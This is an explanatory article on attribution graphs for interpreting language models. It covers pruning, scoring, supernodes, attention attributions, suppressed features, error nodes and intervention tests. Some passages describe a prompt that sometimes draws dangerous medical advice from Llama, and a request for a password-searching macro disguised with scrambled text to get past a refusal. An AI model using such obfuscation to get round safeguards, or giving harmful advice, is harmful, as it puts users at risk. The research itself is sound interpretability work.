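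The software next prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It rescales each target node's inputs so that they again add up to 1, and recomputes the influences. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output. For an edge into an output node, the software uses the token's probability instead of the influence. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. In the example, with the two error nodes gone, the embedding supplies all of the feature's input, and the logit gets 2/3 of its input from the feature and 1/3 from the embedding. The three edges score 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. It takes all three to reach 98%, so the software keeps them all.

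Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds can be interpreted only "very roughly speaking" as the share of influence that survives, partly because the total counts a path once for every node on it. In the example the total is 1.57, although the embedding and error nodes alone account for the whole output. Keeping 80% of the total is therefore not the same as explaining 80% of the output, and other scores are needed to measure how much a pruned graph explains.

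### The replacement score and the completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In an unpruned graph, it is the summed influence of the embedding nodes, which is 38/49, or 0.78, in the example. The remaining 0.22 traces back to errors.

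The completeness score measures single steps instead of whole paths. It is the average, across all nodes that have inputs, of the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes with more influence. In the example, errors supply 1/7 of the feature's input and 1/7 of the logit's, so the score is 6/7, or about 0.86, whatever the weights.

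The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. If a path traced back from the output passes through five features and then ends in an error node, the replacement score counts the whole path as unexplained because it never reaches the prompt. The completeness score gives what Ameisen and colleagues call "partial credit" for the five explained steps.

When the researchers score a pruned graph, they treat everything they removed as error. Removing the two error nodes from the example therefore changes neither score. Removing the feature as well would lower both scores to 0.29, because the only explained input left would be the embedding's direct edge, which supplies 2/7 of the logit's input.

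They report the result for another invented acronym. The 18-layer model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. On this prompt, the default is already well into the range where removing each node loses much more completeness. A person can study 55 nodes in a reasonable time, but almost a third of the input to the nodes that matter is unexplained in the graph.

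The same scores can be used to compare transcoders. On the patent prompt mentioned in the comparison of CLTs and PLTs, the shares of influence that went back to the tokens are the graphs' replacement scores, 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. Their completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. Ameisen and colleagues report that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the average scores on their test set more than anything else. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

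The two graphs have almost the same completeness but differ greatly in replacement, probably because walks back to the prompt take more steps in one than in the other. If each step back has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a walk of 2.2 steps reaches the prompt 61% of the time. At 78% per step, a success rate of 37% corresponds to 4 steps. These rough estimates are close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 that the researchers measured for the two kinds of transcoder on a different prompt.

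Intervention experiments are needed to test whether a feature's influence predicts the effect of removing that feature from the original model, because neither score measures this. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to guide improvements to their transcoders and to find prompts where the method does badly, but say they don't consider the scores something to optimise for their own sake.

### What gets lost with the signs

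Influence ignores the sign of an edge, which distorts even the small example. With signed weights, the embedding contributes 3.0 × 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.4 to the logit, the first error node contributes −0.4 and the second contributes 0.5, for a total of 3.5. The embedding's share is therefore 97%, but its influence is only 0.78. The first error node has a positive influence of 0.08 even though it lowers the logit.

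The distortion is worse when large inputs cancel. If a feature receives +5 from source P, −5 from source Q and +1 from source R, its net input is +1, the same as R's contribution. Without the signs, P and Q each get a share of 5/11 and R gets 1/11. If these were the only nodes, an 80% threshold would keep P and Q and drop R. The pruned graph would then show only two inputs that cancel, which don't explain why the feature is active.

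There is some justification for ranking P and Q first. Removing P alone would lower the feature's input from 1 to −4, and removing Q alone would raise it to 6, so each matters more than R on its own. The measure fails more clearly if P and Q have a common cause. Suppose one embedding drives both in equal proportion. Halving the embedding changes the feature's input from 5 − 5 + 1 to 2.5 − 2.5 + 1, which is still 1. The embedding's influence on the feature is 10/11 even though it has no net effect on it.

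Ameisen and colleagues mention another option: setting negative weights to zero. Then P gets 5/6, R gets 1/6 and Q disappears, although Q reduces the feature's input from 6 to 1. Keeping the signs wouldn't solve the problem either, because the shares of P, Q and R would be 500%, −500% and 100%, and it makes no sense to add such numbers until they reach 80%. The edges shown after pruning do keep their signs, so an analyst can notice cancellation among the remaining nodes, but can't see a node that pruning removed because others outweighed it.

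The thresholds also affect what people see, and the theory doesn't determine their values. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary and say they set the values by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret. Users of the circuit-tracer library set both thresholds themselves, and Hanna and colleagues give an example that keeps 95% of the edge score rather than 98%. A feature's absence from a published graph is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

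### Supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes appear to have the same role. In the "DAG" graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine them into a supernode, a group of nodes that the analyst treats as one. The boxes in their simplified diagrams are supernodes.

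To draw an edge between two supernodes, the software has to combine many edges into one number. Take a target group $T$ and a source group $S$. For each node $t$ in $T$, let $g_t$ be the share of its input that comes from $S$, and $f_t$ the share that comes from outside $T$. The edge between the two groups then has the weight

$$\frac{\sum_{t} f_t\, g_t}{\sum_{t} f_t}.$$

This is an average over the nodes in the target group, weighted by the share of each node's input that comes from outside the group. Suppose the group has two nodes. The first gets all of its input from outside, 60% of it from the source group. The second gets 75% of its input from the first and 10% from the source group. The edge is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.35. The weighting makes sense because the second node mostly passes on what the first has already received, so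 its inputs are weaker evidence of where the group gets its information.

Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by hand, using criteria that depend on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or by edges, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

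This leaves a lot of room for judgement. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to Michael Jordan along with unrelated things. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Including it is defensible because it probably does carry information about Jordan on this prompt, but a reader who saw only the supernode's label wouldn't guess that it was there. Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in the examples.

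The choice of groups affects how a graph is tested as well as how it is presented, because researchers usually intervene on whole supernodes. The analyst picks these groups with a mechanism in mind. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure the quality of their groupings, but leave readers to judge whether they are sensible. They also don't calculate how much of the output their simplified diagrams explain, because they often deliberately omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

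### Automating the grouping

Hanna and colleagues describe grouping and labelling as "highly manual", and both take a lot of time. Researchers have begun to automate the work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by their responses to a set of deliberately varied prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate every step from the graph to a written description of each group. Their graphs use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, but they say the rest of the system would work with other kinds of graph.

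ADAG gives each neuron a profile with two parts for every prompt in a dataset. One part records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. The system then compares neurons by their profiles. If $a$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs on a prompt and $b$ the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

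$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. This harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions therefore have a similarity of zero. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, but a person still has to choose how many.

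Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, with questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a common clustering method. The clusters were also much more even in size than those from k-means, but they weren't very distinct. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that members of a cluster resemble each other much more than they resemble outsiders. One variant of the method reached 0.27, but its clusters were less even in size and mixed opposite effects more often.

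To label a cluster, one language model writes descriptions based on the profiles, and another tries to predict the profiles from each description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. For eight hand-built supernodes, the model's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of the outputs, the model scored 0.81 and the human 0.65. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because its score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same test. It also involved only one human annotator. Still, the model seems at least competitive.

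The full system found a recognisable version of the Dallas circuit. Llama normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a cluster for the first token of capital cities, the model answered "Texas". Most of the other clusters had little effect, and many had labels about other states. Some descriptions were poor. For example, the one for the inputs of an Iowa cluster mentions "Rapids" in connection with New York City, when the relevant place is presumably Cedar Rapids.

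A second experiment is a harder test of the labels, because the researchers didn't know the circuit in advance. It used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and can't remember which of five pills to take next. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. For each cluster, they generated 50 answers with it switched off and 50 with its activations doubled.

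| ADAG's label for the cluster | Harmful answers, cluster off | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The clusters are clearly related to the behaviour, and the first one acts as its label suggests, although switching it off made 21% of the answers incoherent, compared with 5% normally. Two of the clusters had the opposite effect from what their labels suggest: harmful answers disappeared when the researchers switched off "medication safety deflection" and doubled when they switched off "unsafe pill advice framing". ADAG can thus find groups of neurons that matter far faster than a person could, but its labels are guesses that someone still has to check by intervening on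 the model.

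## What the frozen forward pass leaves out

Pruning removes nodes and edges from the graph, but even the full graph doesn't show why heads attended where they did, which features other features suppressed, or where the contents of the error nodes came from.

An edge is wrong if it shows an effect that the original model doesn't have, and researchers can discover this by intervening on the model. But checking the edges won't reveal these omissions, because every edge in a graph can be correct while the graph still lacks the step a reader wants explained.

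### Why a head attended where it did

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed for this prompt, features for "Sally" have direct edges to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. These edges are accurate, since attention heads did copy the name from its first occurrence to the end of the prompt. But the heads could have copied from any earlier token, and the graph doesn't show why they copied from this one.

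Researchers have long had an explanation for how simple models continue repeated sequences. Transformers with only two attention layers develop induction heads, which work together with heads in the first layer. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to the position after the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods could uncover this mechanism, so their own method might count as a step backward here.

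The replacement and completeness scores don't measure what freezing attention leaves out, because frozen attention counts as explained in both. If a graph traced the whole output back to the token "Sally", its replacement score would be a perfect 1 even though the induction step was missing.

The gap is more serious on a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this answer mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945, which is the only interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspected that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to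 wherever the "correct answer" features are active and copy the letter from there, but they couldn't check this with the graph.

Frozen attention can also make a token look less important than it is. In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word acts mostly by changing where heads attend. They report that leaving out this attention step makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

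### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both examples with a method for explaining attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one it attends from (the query side, $x_q$) and the one it might attend to (the key side, $x_k$):

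$$s = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k .$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. This is a quadratic form: the score is linear in each of the two vectors as long as the other stays the same. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of feature vectors $v$, scaled by their activations $a$, plus a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

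$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error},$$

where $i$ runs over the features active on the query side and $j$ over those on the key side. Each term is a QK attribution, the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 235 active features on each side, the average for the largest Haiku CLT, a single head would have about 55,000 pairs for each pair of positions. The researchers sort the terms by size and look at the largest.

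A large term doesn't always matter, though, because the softmax makes positions compete. Only the differences between their scores affect where the head attends. Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" could attend to just two tokens, with these invented scores:

| Contribution to the score | At "Sally" | At "visiting" |
|---|---|---|
| Family-related feature × "name of an aunt" feature | 2 | 0 |
| Query feature × key-side bias | 3 | 3 |
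| Total | 5 | 3 |

The softmax gives "Sally" 88% of the attention. Without the second row, the scores would be 2 and 0, and "Sally" would still get 88%. But the second row is the larger term at "Sally", so it would come first in a sorted list. A real head can easily have such terms, because the key-side bias is the same at every position. A head may also attend to one token mostly because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for all positions, so they can find such cases, but only by inspecting the terms manually.

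To use QK attributions in a graph, researchers also have to know which heads are behind each edge. An edge between CLT features combines too many paths through the heads for anyone to separate them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per edge. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, its head loading, is

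$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h ,$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions.

Using residual-stream autoencoders makes effects that pass through an MLP nonlinear again, a problem transcoders had solved. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs without these autoencoders, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

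### What the attention patterns revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt appear to combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads first copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", and their attention scores come mainly from pairing features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This mechanism resembles textbook induction, but it matches partly on categories such as "name of an aunt or uncle" as well as on words.

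Kamath and colleagues tested the account on the heads with high loadings between the two positions, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only from the calculation of those heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

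For the multiple-choice question, the results support the earlier guess. The relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers suppressed these features on option B, added them to A or C, and report that the effects on Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism. But they couldn't determine how Haiku computes the "correct answer" features. These seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

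In the most surprising case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence of the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. The "Yes" depends on a feature for plausible properties and the "No" on a feature for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ.

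One set of attention heads carries the signal if the color fits the object, and another set carries it if the color doesn't. Pairs of banana and yellow features raise the attention scores of the first set and lower those of the second, while banana and red features do the opposite. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The answer depends on which set carries the signal, but a standard attribution graph would hide this because it adds up the contributions of all heads.

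### Replacing or simplifying attention

QK attributions explain the model's own heads, which may not be the best units of analysis. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of attention superposition, in which several heads jointly carry out one function, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained "multi-token transcoders" on an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature reads from one position and moves its activation to others through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. If functions are spread over heads this way, a correct account of one head explains only part of a function.

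Multi-token transcoders use the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace whole attention layers with a large number of simple heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but training had problems that the team couldn't solve. In another experiment, they tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but the results didn't match the original patterns well. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help.

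Others have had more success with replacement layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes to the residual stream along a single direction. Some are cleaner versions of known types, such as induction heads. In automated tests, He and colleagues found the heads about as interpretable as SAE features.

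OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, combined these heads with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. It released the heads for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that users of the site can now compute graphs with them for that model. Attention units have their own nodes in these graphs, each listing the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. This is the closest outside researchers have come to a graph that includes the missing step. But the new heads are themselves trained approximations, so they can miss part of what the original attention does or do it differently.

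Two other methods work without a replacement for attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which a query feature and a key feature align to produce a high attention score. They found subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (keeping track of which items belong together). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single forward pass to find the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

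Another approach is to simplify the model rather than improve the explanation. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give each attention head an on/off switch for every pair of positions, then train the model to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50.

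Draye and colleagues then trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. In the sparse model, they needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Computing the attention attributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

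The drawback is that these graphs explain the sparse model rather than the original. The sparse model predicts text about as well, but Draye and colleagues describe the training as letting the model reorganise its connections, so a circuit in the sparse model may not exist in the original. A company could deploy the sparse model and study that, but the method is little help in understanding a model that is already in use.

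### Features that other features switched off

Attribution graphs would be unmanageable if they included inactive features, and leaving these out is mostly harmless. Most features are inactive on any given token because nothing activates them. But some are inactive because another feature suppressed them, and that suppression can determine the output.

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they studied why Haiku makes things up. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The graph traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These features receive input from others that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features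 are weaker or off because features for known people and known answers suppress them.

An ordinary graph for the answer "Basketball" would not show this suppression for features that it turned off completely, because a feature with zero activation has no influence on the output. Such a feature can still have incoming edges, whose sum stays below its threshold. Researchers can therefore add an inactive feature to the graph and trace what suppressed it, provided they know which of the millions of features to add.

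To find out, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two prompts. They identified the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt, then traced the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt. Interventions supported their findings. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

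The same circuit helps explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognised the name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

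Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Comparing two prompts reveals a suppressed feature only if the feature is active on one of them, and choosing such a prompt usually requires some idea of what the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes away some of the appeal of a method meant for exploring without a hypothesis. They suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, which would not require a second prompt. In their multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues still list how to find important suppressive edges as an open question. Using weights that hold across prompts doesn't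 avoid the problem if researchers filter them by how often two features are active together, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it suppresses.

### What the transcoder failed to reconstruct

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The error for Haiku's CLT was roughly twice as high, at 21.7%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* explains that this kind of normalised error is the share of the variance in the MLP outputs that a transcoder leaves unexplained.

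The share of influence on the output that comes from error nodes can be much larger than the transcoder's average error. On the patent prompt, it was 39% even with the CLT whose average error was 11.5%. The error also varies widely between prompts, because a transcoder does worst on text unlike its training data.

In an extreme example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but disguised the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. Haiku refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku got from the garbled text to the refusal. This failure matters because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

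Error nodes can contain information that the model needs, not just noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier method that built circuits from sparse features and kept the unexplained remainder as error nodes. The survey reports that removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Unlike missing attention steps and suppressed features, error nodes are visible in the graph, so an analyst can see where the explanation is incomplete.

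CLTs and larger dictionaries reduce the role of error nodes, but other attempts to do so have brought modest improvements or made things worse. In their multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues added a linear shortcut to their transcoders. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but not the share of influence that came from error nodes, probably because the shortcut passed on errors from earlier layers. They also trained transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

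*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tries a different change, which lets a CLT divide a fixed number of active features among its layers as each token requires. With 360 active features per token, this raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04 compared with giving every layer the same number, but raised the completeness score by only 0.008. According to the multi-lab review, error nodes are still so common in many graphs that researchers can't trace the circuits they care about.

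## How faithfulness to one prompt is defined and tested

Besides leaving out steps, a graph can show steps that the original model doesn't take. Researchers check for this by changing features inside the original model and measuring the result.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

People use at least four standards when they ask whether an explanation fits a model, and it is easy to mix them up. On the Dallas prompt, they are:

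- Reproducing the output: the replacement also answers "Austin".
- Sufficiency: the nodes left after pruning account for "Austin" without much help from errors or from the nodes that pruning removed.
- Necessity: the model would stop answering "Austin" if a given part of the graph were missing.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the original model gets to "Austin" by the steps in the graph, so it goes through Texas where the graph does.

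The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model meets the first standard on every prompt, so meeting it is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed a single fact in a language model with MEMIT, a method for editing facts stored in the weights, but kept the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The researchers conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model.

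Sufficiency and necessity also differ from mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict because they often find several mechanisms contributing to an output in parallel. Haiku has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. If the shortcut were strong enough to produce "Austin" on its own, the Texas features wouldn't be necessary, even though Haiku would still be using them.

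In much of the research on circuits, "faithfulness" means something closer to sufficiency. Researchers keep the circuit, replace the activations in the rest of the model, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result depends on which replacement activations they use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing circuits that researchers already understood. On a task about which of two years is greater, the faithfulness score ranked circuits in the wrong order 4.4% of the time when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and 53.4% of the time, close to chance, when they were zeros. Some circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour.

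Ameisen and colleagues change a few features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. They don't remove everything outside the graph.

### Constrained patching

The original model has no transcoder features, so researchers cannot switch one off directly. They can instead change the part of the MLP outputs that the feature accounts for. This is simple for a PLT feature, which writes to one layer, but harder for a CLT feature, which writes to many. In the graph, an edge from a CLT feature adds up the effects of its writes to all the layers before the target.

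Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, store its MLP outputs and attention patterns, and compute the feature's activation $a_s$.
2. They choose a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the activation. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, they work out what the MLP output would be with the feature changed and everything else the same:
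$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}.$$
4. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and run the rest of the model from there. The later MLPs compute their outputs as usual, but the attention patterns stay as they were on the unchanged prompt.

Letting the model run while adding or subtracting the feature's decoder vector at each layer can count the same effect twice. In an invented example, a feature at layer 1 writes one unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and one unit to that of layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. A researcher wants to switch the feature off.

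| | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decoder subtracted while the model runs | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the layer-3 MLP has already stopped writing because it no longer receives anything from layer 2, but the researcher still subtracts another unit. This excess could become large over many layers. Constrained patching avoids it by calculating all the changes in advance from the stored outputs.

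The drawback is that the experimenter has to choose where the range ends. If it covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed, and the experiment couldn't show how the model responds. Most knock-on effects within the range are lost. For example, a change applied to layers 1 to 5 may alter the input of a feature at layer 3, but that feature can't pass the change on to the MLPs at layers 4 and 5.

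Iterative patching keeps these effects. After changing a feature, the software recomputes the CLT features layer by layer from the altered residual stream, using each layer's new values to compute the next, until the end of the range. It then puts the resulting stream back into the original model. This captures more of what the feature does, but the CLT, not the original model, computes the effects within the range. Errors can also build up as the software repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default, so two experiments with the same features and strengths can measure different things.

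### Suppressing the words of an acronym

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activity of one supernode at a time by −1 and measured the activity of the others as a fraction of its original value. Suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for its initial. The "say DA_" features, which promote a D followed by an A, responded to the suppression of both "Digital" and "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

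Reversing the "say _A" or "say DA_" supernode at the same strength had only a minor effect on the logit for "DAG". Suppressing "say _A" made a difference only when the researchers used a factor of −5. They point out that "say _A" contains one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" affects the output indirectly, through "say DA_".

In the graph, the "Analytics" features raise the logit mostly through supernodes at layer 13 and above. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore grow as the patched range gets longer, level off before layer 13, and then shrink, because a range that includes the later supernodes prevents them from responding to the suppression. The size of the effect thus depends partly on where the experimenter ends the range.

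### Replacing Texas with another state

Lindsey and colleagues first tested the Dallas graph by suppressing each group of features in Haiku. They had fixed the labels and groupings beforehand, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

| Suppressed features | Features that became weaker | Features largely unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" |

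The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Suppressing the features for each half of the question affected that half's own branch, whereas general damage to the model would probably have weakened everything. Haiku's answers also changed in a sensible way. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, it named other state capitals, and with the "say a capital" features suppressed, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

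The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with other places. Features for places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit active on this prompt.

If the researchers had only suppressed "Texas" and Haiku had stopped answering "Austin", the evidence would have been weaker, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose an answer. Few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had switched on. The result also comes from Haiku itself, not from the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the check partly independent of the transcoder, because a transcoder that misrepresented Haiku's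 computation would tend to predict effects that Haiku then failed to show. The check is only partly independent because the transcoder also supplies the features that the researchers change.

The same swap worked on Gemma-2 (2B), where Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21. They chose this range because it was late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. In their multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma's graph also contains shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The successful swap is useful confirmation on a second model, but it is not fully independent because Lindsey and Ameisen co-authored circuit-tracer with Hanna.

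### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Some of these results follow almost necessarily from how the edges are calculated. With attention frozen, one feature acts directly on another through fixed linear weights, and the software uses those same weights to calculate the edge between them. If feature A has a strong positive edge to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B's input, and is guaranteed to do so when the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream.

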